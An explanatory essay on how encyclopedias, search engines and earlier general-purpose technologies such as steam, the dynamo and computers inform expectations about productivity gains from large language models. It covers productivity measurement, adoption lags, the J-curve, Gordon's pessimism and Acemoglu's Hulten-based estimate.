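# Search engines, encyclopedias and large language models: what earlier information tools suggest about when AI raises productivity

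## What is being compared, and how an effect on the economy is measured

Encyclopedias, search engines and large language models all give people access to knowledge that others have already written down. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. People often use the long record of the older tools to guess how language models will affect work and economic growth, and their guesses differ widely. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount comes from measuring different things, or measuring the same thing from different starting dates.

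### The tools

The printed encyclopedia took its modern form in the eighteenth century. Diderot and d'Alembert began publishing the *Encyclopédie* in Paris in 1751, and the first *Encyclopædia Britannica* appeared in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771. A printed encyclopedia provides articles arranged by headword, and their text is fixed once printed. The reader has to guess the right headword, read the article, judge whether it is out of date, and apply it to the problem at hand.

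Microsoft released Bookshelf, a collection of reference books on CD-ROM, in 1987 and the encyclopedia Encarta in 1993. By 2008 the full English edition of Encarta had more than 62,000 articles, and Microsoft discontinued it a year later. Users typed a word and got an article, often with maps, sound or video. They could find an article faster than on paper, but reading and using it took about as long as before.

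Web search arrived in the mid-1990s. WebCrawler, the first engine to search the full text of web pages, opened in April 1994 with just over 4,000 sites. AltaVista opened in December 1995 and went from 300,000 hits on its first day to more than 80 million a day in 1997. Google followed at the end of the decade. A search engine takes a few keywords and returns a ranked list of links. The user still has to open the pages, read and reconcile them, and decide which to trust, a judgment an encyclopedia's editors used to make.

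Wikipedia, which volunteers write and anyone can read for free, launched in January 2001. Readers use it much as they used Encarta, except that an article may have changed that morning and they may want to check its sources. All of these are reference tools, meaning tools used mainly to deliver existing knowledge on request.

Language models came into mass use when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The user writes a request in ordinary sentences and gets back a composed answer or a draft. The model does much of the reading and combining that a search engine leaves to its user. The user still has to check the result, which may be wrong in ways that are hard to spot, and fit it to their purpose. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that such systems also produce things no earlier reference tool did, such as computer code, images and chemical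 structures. They also describe "agentic" systems, which collect information, make decisions and act, for instance by finding a flight, booking it and dealing with a price change. With these, the user still has to say what they want and check that they got it. People disagree about whether such a system should be called a reference tool.

### Output per hour, and what lies behind it

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, including equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* gives an example of three firms digging trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so both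 firms use the same total inputs and have the same total factor productivity. Carlos has the same inputs as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, so his total factor productivity is 50% higher than theirs. It is hard to say why, though he may schedule or train his workers better.

For a whole economy, statisticians cannot look into each trench. They work backwards from totals, with a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook of methods, gives the formula, which in words is:

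growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

The shares are the fractions of total income that go to capital and to labour. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and capital earns a third of all income. Then total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1.33 − 0.67, or 1%. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1, or 2%. The extra point comes from workers having more equipment: capital per hour grew by 3%, and a third of that is 1%. (The Bureau also adjusts for changes in workers' skills and experience, which this example leaves out.)

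The distinction between output per hour and total factor productivity matters for AI because AI needs a lot of capital. If firms buy enough computers, output per hour can rise while total factor productivity does not. Even if total factor productivity rises while a tool spreads, that does not show that the tool caused the rise. Total factor productivity growth is whatever output growth remains after subtracting the contribution of inputs that statisticians can measure, so it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology.

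The Bureau's main productivity figures also leave out government, households and nonprofits that serve households, because statisticians estimate output there mostly from what people earn, and measured productivity could hardly ever rise under that method. This excludes public school teachers, who are significant users of reference tools. If a teacher uses an encyclopedia, a search engine or a chatbot to prepare lessons in half the time, the figures for the business sector will not show it.

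Some of the benefit is not counted in any measure of output. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. A family that would have paid $500 for an encyclopedia and buys it for $200 has a surplus of $300. If the same family would pay $10 a month for a search engine that is free, its surplus is $10 a month. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard total of what an economy produces, is based on market prices, so it includes the advertising that pays for the search engine but not the family's $10 surplus.

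### How widely, and how much

Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a tool at all. Intensity of use is the share of working time or tasks in which adopters use it. If eight of the ten people in an office have signed up for a chatbot and each uses it for one task in twenty, adoption is 80%, intensity is 5%, and the tool is used for 4% of the office's work. Surveys show a similar gap. In late 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 27% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday.

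Diffusion is the spread of adoption and intensity through an economy. Hall and Khan, in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe it as the result of many separate decisions, each made by comparing uncertain benefits with uncertain costs. In a classic example, hybrid corn's share of the planted area in the American Midwest rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its ceiling. This S-shaped curve has been the standard picture of diffusion since the 1950s.

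That curve counts adopters, which can mislead because it doesn't show how intensively they use the technology. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated both adoption delays and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The delay before a new technology reached poor countries shrank towards that of rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew. In their model, this growing gap accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the intensity gap had closed for recent mobile networks. That finding deserves some caution because the data for those networks count the people covered by a signal, which is closer to availability than to use.

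A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The electric dynamo is a standard example. Factories of every kind adopted it, electricity got cheaper, and people redesigned factories and invented new products around it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, use the same three criteria but add that most technologies meet each of them to some extent, so the label is a matter of degree. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of historical examples that includes writing, printing, the computer and the internet, but no encyclopedia or search engine. The list can't settle much, but it suggests that a general-purpose technology should be distinguished from its applications. Printing may well be a general-purpose technology while the encyclopedia is only one of the things people printed, and the same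 goes for the internet and search. Comparing AI with the internet is therefore different from comparing it with Google.

### Four dates

People who ask how long a technology took to produce economic benefits often confuse four dates: its invention, its first adoption, its intensive use, and its first visible effect in national statistics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan similarly separates a new AI capability (the language model), a product built on it (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps with it), and later adaptation.

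The lag between a technology and its effect on productivity depends on the starting date. Suppose that in 2000 engineers demonstrate a program that sorts legal documents. The first law firms buy it in 2006, most lawyers use it every day by 2015, and statisticians see output per hour in legal services pick up in 2018. The lag is 18 years from invention, 12 from first adoption and 3 from intensive use. All three numbers are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare the 18 years for this program with 3 years for a newer one, counted from a later stage, and conclude that technology now takes a sixth as long to raise productivity.

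In published comparisons, the measured lag depends on the chosen start date. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that one could date electricity from Edison's light bulb in 1879 or from New York's first large power station in 1882. They prefer 1894, when electricity supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Productivity measures began to rise only after 1915, so the lag is 36 years from the first date and 21 from the last. Fink and colleagues date the personal computer and the internet from the year of invention, while *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, dates them from the first mass-market version.

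| Technology | Earlier starting date | Later starting date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1879, Edison's light bulb | 1894, 1% of horsepower in the median industry | 15 years |
| Personal computer | 1973, invention | 1981, IBM PC | 8 years |
| Internet | 1983, invention | 1995, opening to commercial traffic | 12 years |
| Language models | 2017, the transformer (the design behind today's models) | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years |

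In December 2026, language models are nine years old if counted from 2017, and four if counted from their mass-market launch in 2022. The personal computer was four years past its mass-market launch in 1985, and the internet in 1999.

The end of the interval is also a problem. Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 14 years for personal computers and 6 for the internet. This lag runs from invention to arrival in a country, so it doesn't show when productivity changed. The timing of productivity gains depends on the size of the sectors involved as well as on the quality of the tool. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power's gains came only after 1830 because the sectors that first used steam were a small part of the British economy. If output per hour doubles in a sector that makes up 1% of the economy, total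 output rises by about 1%.

### A higher level or faster growth

If a tool makes everyone 2% more productive and takes ten years to spread, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over those ten years. Growth then returns to its old rate, but output stays permanently 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect. With a growth effect, growth stays 0.2 points higher, so output is 2% higher after ten years, 6% after thirty and about 10% after fifty.

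The two kinds of effect look the same for the first ten years. Language models have been in mass use for only four, so productivity data alone cannot show which kind is under way. Either kind is also hard to detect. Labour productivity in American business outside farming has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1947, and that rate commonly moves by more than 0.2 points from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to any particular tool. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the effect is even harder to detect in the early years. When use climbs from 10% of workers to 90% in ten years, the tool's yearly contribution peaks at around 0.22 points halfway through and is much smaller at either end.

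Baily and colleagues illustrate each case with an invention. The light bulb had a level effect, because it made workplaces brighter and safer but brought no further direct gains once every workplace had electric light. The dynamo raised growth for longer, because each improvement and each new use led to more of both. The compound microscope represents another class, the "invention of a method of invention", which makes research more efficient and so can sustain faster growth. In 2025 they concluded that generative AI belongs with both the dynamo and the microscope. They based this on the kind of technology it is, with little measured productivity to go on, so their conclusion is much more useful for judging how long the gains might last than how big they will be.

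The existing growth trend already includes the contributions of earlier information technology, and those contributions fade. If search engines and other tools of their time were adding 0.2 percentage points a year to growth and that contribution has now ended, a new tool that adds 0.2 points would only keep growth at its previous rate. Growth statistics would show no change, even though the new tool contributed as much as the old ones did.

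### Four readings of the precedents

People who compare language models with encyclopedias and search engines have reached four different conclusions. Some expect large gains that come late because firms must first reorganise their work, as they had to with computers, which Solow said could be seen everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Others expect the gains to be small, or to stop once the tool has spread, because looking things up has only ever been a modest part of most jobs. A third group thinks the gains are large but reach people mainly as consumer surplus, which GDP does not count. A fourth rejects the comparison, arguing that a language model can do the work itself, whereas the earlier tools only gave people information that helped them do it.

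## The view that large gains come late because work must first be reorganised

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked in a book review that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculate in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that output per hour in business outside farming grew by only 1.4% a year between 1974 and 1990. Economists call this the Solow paradox. One well-known explanation is that a powerful new tool raises productivity little until people reorganise their work around it, which can take decades, but that the gains are then large. People who expect language models to follow the same course are not troubled by weak early productivity figures.

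### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David argued for this view in 1990 by comparing the computer with the electric dynamo. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor. Many then moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines. They could get rid of the shafts and belts only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive wasted less energy, but Devine thinks the greater benefit was that factories got more output from the same workers and equipment.

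Much of the extra output came from changing the factory building. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the old shafts and belts hung overhead, so the walls had to be strong enough to brace them. Without the shafts and belts, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Materials moved faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped all the others, but owners who only attached a motor to the old shaft got almost none of these benefits.

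The productivity figures fit this sequence well. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. On a measure that also counts purchased energy as an input, growth was about 5.1 percentage points faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth picked up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

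Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Replacing a steam-age factory that still worked was usually unprofitable, and power from the regional electricity companies became cheap only after about 1914 to 1917.

David and Wright think the surge in productivity came from expensive labour as well as electrification. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then passed laws that kept it from resuming. After 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to raise output per hour.

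Britain provides a rough test because by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones did. But total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, compared with a rise of 4.6 points on the most comparable American figures. Wages had jumped in Britain too, and David and Wright suspect that the difference lay in management, hiring and schooling. The American surge was also short, with the growth rate falling back to about 2% after 1929.

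### Steam's longer wait

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added to the growth of British labour productivity, counting both stationary engines and railways:

| Period | Contribution of steam, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
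| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

He puts the lag for steam at about 80 years, against about 40 for electricity counted from the first commercial power stations. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the same research, gives about 100 years. The peak ran from 1850 to 1870, so the lag is about 80 years measured to its start and about 100 measured to its end.

This lag had a different cause from the one in David's story. Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so for many purposes a water wheel was cheaper. Steam caught up with water as a source of power only in 1830. High-pressure steam became economic in textile mills after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. A mill owner who stayed with water in 1800 did so because steam was too expensive, not because he was slow to reorganise.

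A new tool's effects can therefore come late because the tool is still poor or expensive, or because its users have not yet changed how they work. Engineers can shorten the first kind of delay. Language models have improved far faster than steam engines did, so the lag for steam is probably too long an estimate for them. Steam is a much weaker guide to how quickly a hospital or an insurance company can change its procedures.

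Crafts also found that steam, even at its peak, added less to growth than computers and communications equipment did in the years when Solow was complaining about them. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) had already suggested that its contribution was relatively large before 1995, and Crafts finds it odd that people expected so much so soon.

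### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied the idea of a delayed payoff to the measurement of productivity. A new general-purpose technology needs complementary investment in training, redesigned processes, data and organisation. Statisticians count the workers who do this as inputs, but do not count much of what they produce as output.

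Suppose an insurance firm has 100 workers who each handle 10 claims a day. The firm buys an AI system and moves 5 workers to redesigning how it handles claims. For two years, the other 95 handle 950 claims a day. When the new process is ready, the 5 workers return to claims, and all 100 now handle 11 a day each.

| | Claims a day | Measured output per worker | Output if redesign counts at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
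| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| First year | 950 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Second year | 950 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Third year onwards | 1,100 | 11 | 1,100 |

Measured productivity falls by 5%, stays down for a year, and then jumps by nearly 16%, roughly tracing a letter J. The workers were no less productive in the first two years, because 5 of them were doing useful redesign work that was not counted. The jump in the third year also overstates the gain. Output really rises by 10%, and part of that is the return on the two years of redesign work. If an investment like this has to earn 20% a year, that return accounts for 20 of the 100 extra claims, and the other 80 are a gain in total factor productivity.

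For a whole economy the error is approximately:

error in measured productivity growth = (hidden capital's share of income × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)

Early on, hidden investment grows quickly from almost nothing while the stock of hidden capital is still small. Leaving out the investment therefore affects measured growth more than leaving out the capital, and official productivity growth is too low. Later, the investment levels off while firms use the capital they have built up, and official growth is too high.

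When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American figures for the hidden investment that goes with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. That gap took a long time to build up. If it had accumulated evenly over forty years, it would have added less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. The adjustment also depends on the value of assets that firms rarely sell, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred from what investors pay for firms with a lot of computer capital. If investors were too optimistic about those firms, the adjustment is too big.

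The dip may be hard to see even if the theory is right, because firms don't all reorganise at once. If a tenth of the economy were in the position of the insurance firm in its first year, total measured output would be 0.5% lower than otherwise. Spread over five years, that is 0.1 percentage points a year, well within the usual ups and downs. Someone looking for the J in national figures could easily miss it, or mistake ordinary variation for it.

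### The American acceleration of 1995 to 2004

David and Wright thought in 1999 that the personal computer was still at the group-drive stage. Many firms had added PCs to their mainframes and used them as terminals for the old systems. Software for desktop publishing and presentation graphics made documents look better and created new tasks, but did little to change how people worked together. David and Wright hoped for more from networks and from purpose-built devices such as supermarket scanners.

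Productivity growth had already picked up. Oliner and Sichel found that output per hour grew by 1.61% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.66% a year from 1996 to 1999. Fast growth lasted until about 2004. Growing one percentage point faster for nine years leaves output per hour about 9% higher than it would have been, which is a large gain.

To divide the credit, Oliner and Sichel apply Solow's method to each kind of equipment separately. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year but earned only 1.4% of income, so it added roughly a quarter of a point to output growth. In 1996–99 the stock grew by 36% a year and its share was 1.8%, which makes about 0.6 points. They then add the efficiency gains in making computers and chips. The acceleration in labour productivity breaks down as follows:

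| Source of the acceleration, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and the chips in them | 0.26 |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| More of other equipment and buildings per hour | 0.04 |
| Workers' skills and experience | −0.13 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.32 |
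| Total | 1.05 |

The first two rows make up about two-thirds of the total, which is the share that Oliner and Sichel attribute to information technology. Their calculation also provides a simpler explanation of Solow's paradox, one that does not depend on reorganising work. In the 1970s and 1980s, computers were too small a part of the capital stock to affect the totals much, however they were used.

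Other economists reached different estimates. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), who used a broader definition of output, attributed 0.46 percentage points of annual output growth in the late 1990s to computer hardware, compared with Oliner and Sichel's 0.62. Robert Gordon at first argued that more efficient computer manufacturing explained the entire lasting improvement in productivity growth. Oliner and Sichel report that, with revised data, he attributed 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage point improvement to it.

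Michael Kiley's estimate, which Oliner and Sichel also discuss, comes closest to the J-curve. Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work. He concluded that computers took 0.27 percentage points a year off growth between 1985 and 1998, but would add about half a point once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel were not convinced, because computers require user training, support and upkeep throughout their lives, so the costs should not fall as sharply as Kiley's model implies.

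If reorganisation was important, its effect should appear mainly in the row for the rest of business, but estimates for that row differ between studies. In Oliner and Sichel's 2002 revision, which Crafts reproduces, total factor productivity growth outside the technology industries slowed slightly, from 0.61 to 0.47 percentage points a year. The newer figure also includes workers' skills and the recession year of 2001. Fernald and Ramnath (2004) used data for individual industries and found instead that most of the acceleration in total factor productivity happened outside the production of information technology.

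The industry studies are better evidence for late gains than the national totals because they show where the improvement came from. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *US productivity growth, 1995–2000*, wholesale trade contributed more to the acceleration than any other sector. In general merchandise, most of the improvement came from Wal-Mart's management innovations and from competitors who had to copy them. Fernald and Ramnath similarly describe retailers that reorganised shops and whole firms in ways that depended on the new technology. This looks a lot like what happened with factory owners in the 1920s, since Wal-Mart's competitors could buy the same computers but also had to change how they managed their stores.

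The later part of the boom supports this view less clearly. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) conclude in *Explaining a Productive Decade* that information technology mattered less after 2000, when firms under pressure to restore profits restructured and cut costs. Some of the productivity growth in those years may have been a delayed effect of the computers of the 1990s. But a firm can also raise output per hour for a while by laying people off and asking the others to work harder, and a few years of data are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

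### How much the young web can have added

There is little evidence that the web and its search engines raised productivity at once, although AltaVista opened in December 1995, just as productivity growth picked up. Oliner and Sichel started from a high estimate of all American electronic commerce in 1999, $135 billion. They assumed that selling online saved a tenth of the cost, since books and CDs were 9 to 16% cheaper online. The saving comes to $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, built up over four years. This added about 0.05 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which had accelerated by more than a full point.

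Their estimate leaves out the time people saved looking things up, and nobody has good figures on that from those years. Suppose, generously, that by 1999 search engines saved a fifth of all workers half an hour in a 40-hour week. That would be 0.25% of all working time, or about 0.06 points a year over four years. The web also gave firms a reason to buy computers and network equipment, so some of its effect is already in the table under information technology. Even so, people who expect late gains should treat 1995 as the year when decades of investment in databases, scanners and office computers began to show. The lag was 14 years if counted from the IBM PC of 1981.

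Steam engines, dynamos and computers are often cited as precedents for late gains. They took a long time to raise productivity, but they all did much more than deliver information. Neither the encyclopedia nor the search engine is an example of a long wait followed by a surge. Expecting a late surge from language models therefore means assuming that they are more like computers than like search engines.

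### Institutions that set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to current AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades. New methods can spread among researchers in weeks, but organisations have to learn what a system is good for, rewrite their procedures and decide who is responsible when it fails. Better models speed up only some of this work. Regulators, courts and professional bodies also have to adapt, and they have good reasons to move carefully.

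The limits are tightest where mistakes can hurt people. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. Finding these problems required trying the tool on real patients, comparing its warnings with what happened and working out what had gone wrong, which a hospital can do only as fast as patients arrive.

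The case for late gains is strongest in medicine, aviation and other fields where errors are serious and hard to reverse. It is weaker in marketing or routine programming, where a worker can try a draft, throw it away and ask for another. If those activities are a large part of the economy, gains in them could show up well before hospitals have finished testing AI. The argument also assumes that people will continue to redesign and check the work themselves. An AI system that could fit into an existing job as a new employee does would require less reorganisation.

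### One light bulb or many

A long wait would be worthwhile only if the eventual gains were large and lasting. In Baily and colleagues' terms, people who expect such gains think language models will be more like the dynamo or the microscope than the light bulb, which gave a one-off gain. Baily and colleagues describe the dynamo's longer effect as a series of overlapping light bulbs. Suppose one new way of using a technology adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for ten years. If somebody invents another equally good use every five years, two are always spreading at once after the first five years, and the technology adds 0.4 points a year for as long as the inventions continue.

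A technology can belong to more than one class, just as the same power station supplied both the light bulb and the factory motor. A lawyer who drafts letters faster with a language model gets a limited gain, as with the light bulb, because there are only so many letters to draft. A law firm that reorganises around cheap document review, and then finds clients who could never afford a lawyer before, is closer to the dynamo. Gains from technologies in the microscope class may take longest, because better research methods raise output only after researchers have used them to discover something and firms have applied the discovery.

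### A lag with no deadline

No disappointing productivity figure can count against the view that large gains come late, because its supporters can always reply that the reorganisation isn't finished. If productivity does rise, they can say the reorganisation has succeeded.

The examples also come from a biased sample. We tell the story of the dynamo because it succeeded. AT&T launched its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, commercially in Pittsburgh in 1970, and very few firms subscribed. In 1975 a believer could have said that businesses needed time to reorganise around video calls. Businesses did reorganise fifty years later, but they used other companies' equipment, and investors in the Picturephone had lost their money long before.

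The insurance firm has the same problem on a small scale. It would have handled 950 claims a day for two years even if its new process had been useless, so nobody could have told success from failure by output until the third year. Weak early results therefore cannot be evidence that a boom is coming. Suppose three in ten heavily promoted technologies transform the economy. If all ten have no visible effect at first, then seeing no effect leaves the chance that a given one will succeed at three in ten. If one of the three successes would have shown up early, seeing no effect lowers that chance to two in nine.

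David and Wright themselves accepted the dynamo as a reason not to give up on the computer too early, but warned that it did not show that a surge must follow, or when. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) later used the same argument in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, suggesting that smartphones and constant connectivity might bring a second delayed payoff, as the PC had. They called this speculation, and their main forecast was for labour productivity to grow by 1.8% a year. Growth averaged less than that for the rest of the decade. Language models may be the delayed payoff, since they learned from what people had put online, but the same kind of argument could be used to defend almost any forecast that had failed so far.

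One better reply is that language models already measurably help people with real tasks, which most failed technologies never did. Baily and colleagues list several field studies, including one in which customer service workers became 14% more productive. These results make it unlikely that the models will have no effect on productivity, but they don't show whether firms will get a single gain or a series of gains.

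The theory also makes predictions about what happens before the payoff. Even when the national accounts miss complementary investment, it can be observed within firms, which have to hire people, retrain them, clean up their data and take workers off their normal jobs. If firms buy AI subscriptions and do none of this, the J-curve gives no reason to expect a later rise in productivity. And if reorganisation is what matters, firms that have redesigned their work should pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing else, as Wal-Mart did in retail. Researchers can check this years before the national figures can settle the question. They need to compare firms that were similar beforehand, because well-managed firms are probably more likely both to reorganise and to grow.

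### What should happen by the mid-2030s

The historical lags give only a loose timetable. Productivity growth accelerated in 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC came out, and the same delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2036. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a 21-year delay for electricity, counted from when it had a small foothold in industry. A delay that long after ChatGPT's release would end in 2043. People who think AI spreads faster than either technology can defend an earlier date, but they should say which of the delays has become shorter.

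Over the next five years, people who hold this view should expect a lot of spending and experimentation, widening gaps between firms, and national productivity growth only slightly higher than before, or even a little lower. Over ten years they should expect a clear improvement in the industries that can most easily reorganise and tolerate mistakes, such as software, customer support and parts of trade and finance. Hospitals, courts and government offices would improve later. If the American experience of 1995 to 2004 is a guide, annual productivity growth would be about one percentage point higher once enough industries had reorganised. Some of the initial increase would not be real, because official figures overstate productivity growth when firms are benefiting from earlier investment that statisticians never counted.

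It would be strong evidence against this view if, by the mid-2030s, firms that had thoroughly redesigned their work around AI were no more productive than firms that had merely bought it. A large and broad rise in productivity within two or three years, before most firms had reorganised, would also count against it.

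## The view that gains from information tools are small or short-lived

American productivity growth slowed while search engines, Wikipedia and then smartphones became part of everyday work. Some economists conclude that tools for finding information bring a modest gain, or one that ends once everyone has them, and they expect much the same from language models.

### Growth before and after 2005

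The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the growth of output per hour in American business outside farming as follows:

| Source of growth, percentage points a year | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| More capital per hour | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Skills and experience | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

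About two-thirds of the fall in productivity growth after 2005 came from total factor productivity, and nearly all the rest from slower growth in the equipment each worker had. Productivity growth fell from 4.3% in 2002 to 1.1% in 2006, so the slowdown began before the financial crisis. The years after 2010, when smartphones gave almost everyone a search engine they could carry, were among the slowest since the Second World War. Newer figures for those years are slightly higher. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half the rate of the boom.

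Giving nearly everyone instant access to information was not enough to keep growth high. Search engines may have helped anyway, since growth might have been lower still without them.

### An office can go digital only once

Robert Gordon, who doubted the computer boom while it was happening, offers an explanation in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018). He describes how secretaries used to retype whole documents, writers did their research in libraries, and parts departments kept their stock lists in huge books. Personal computers, office software and the web replaced all of this within about 25 years. Gordon notes that Google and Wikipedia had reached their present form by 2006. Firms kept buying better computers after that, but they had already made the biggest change in how they worked.

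An analyst who spent four hours a week on research in a library in 1990 might need only one hour to do the same research online in 2005. The web would have saved three hours, or 7.5% of a 40-hour week. Even a search engine that answered every question instantly could then save only the remaining hour, so later improvements to the tool are worth less than the first one.

Gordon contrasts this with the period from 1920 to 1970, when output per hour grew by 2.8% a year. Electricity, engines, running water and modern medicine changed factories, farms and homes. Digital tools transformed office procedures in every industry but did much less for building, mining, teaching or nursing.

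Output per hour rose by about 9% during the short boom and did not fall back afterward, so Gordon has a better argument that the boom was brief than that its gains were small. That 9% came from all digital technology together, and search was one part of it.

The pattern across countries and industries fits Gordon's account only partly. Western Europeans got the same search engines, yet their productivity growth fell from 2.7% to 1.5% a year while American growth was rising, and Gordon admits that the difference is not well understood. Manufacturing productivity growth also slowed, which is hard to explain by offices having finished their switch from paper. *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, puts that growth at 3.8% a year from 1987 to 2005 and 0.4% from 2005 to 2023.

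Retail and wholesale trade fit Gordon's view much better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that these two industries together added 0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth before 2005 and nothing afterwards, which accounts for about a third of the overall fall. Both industries had reorganised around Wal-Mart's methods, and they seem to have finished doing so. Computer manufacturing, which has little to do with how people look things up, accounts for another quarter of the fall.

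Gordon expects AI to follow the same course. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), which also describes his $400 bet with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on productivity growth.

### A formula for the size of the gain

Gordon argues from history. Economists can also estimate the size of the gain directly with a result known as Hulten's theorem, after a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten. In the version they use for AI:

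gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $100 producing everything it makes, including $10 on paperwork. A tool that cuts the cost of paperwork by 20% frees $2 worth of workers and equipment. If they produce something equally valuable elsewhere, total output rises by 2%. The theorem assumes that this happens and that prices reflect what things are worth. It is accurate for small changes. Large cost reductions change the tasks' share of spending, so multiplying the original share by the percentage saved becomes unreliable.

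The formula shows why people who reason from encyclopedias and search engines expect small gains from AI. If looking things up accounts for 5% of the cost of everything an economy produces, making it free raises output by only about 5%, once. Anyone who expects more from a language model has to think it affects a much larger set of tasks.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, applied the formula to AI that year. He needed four inputs:

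- One study had found that AI could substantially speed up tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP.
- A second study, of software that interprets images, had found that automation would pay for itself in 23% of the tasks it examined. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of GDP.
- Trials of AI at work suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs.
- Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so a 27% saving on labour is a 15.4% saving overall.

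In the April 2024 draft, multiplying 4.6% by an overall saving of 15.4% gives 0.71% over ten years. The blog Marginal Revolution discussed that draft in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), has an overall saving of 14.4% and a result of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

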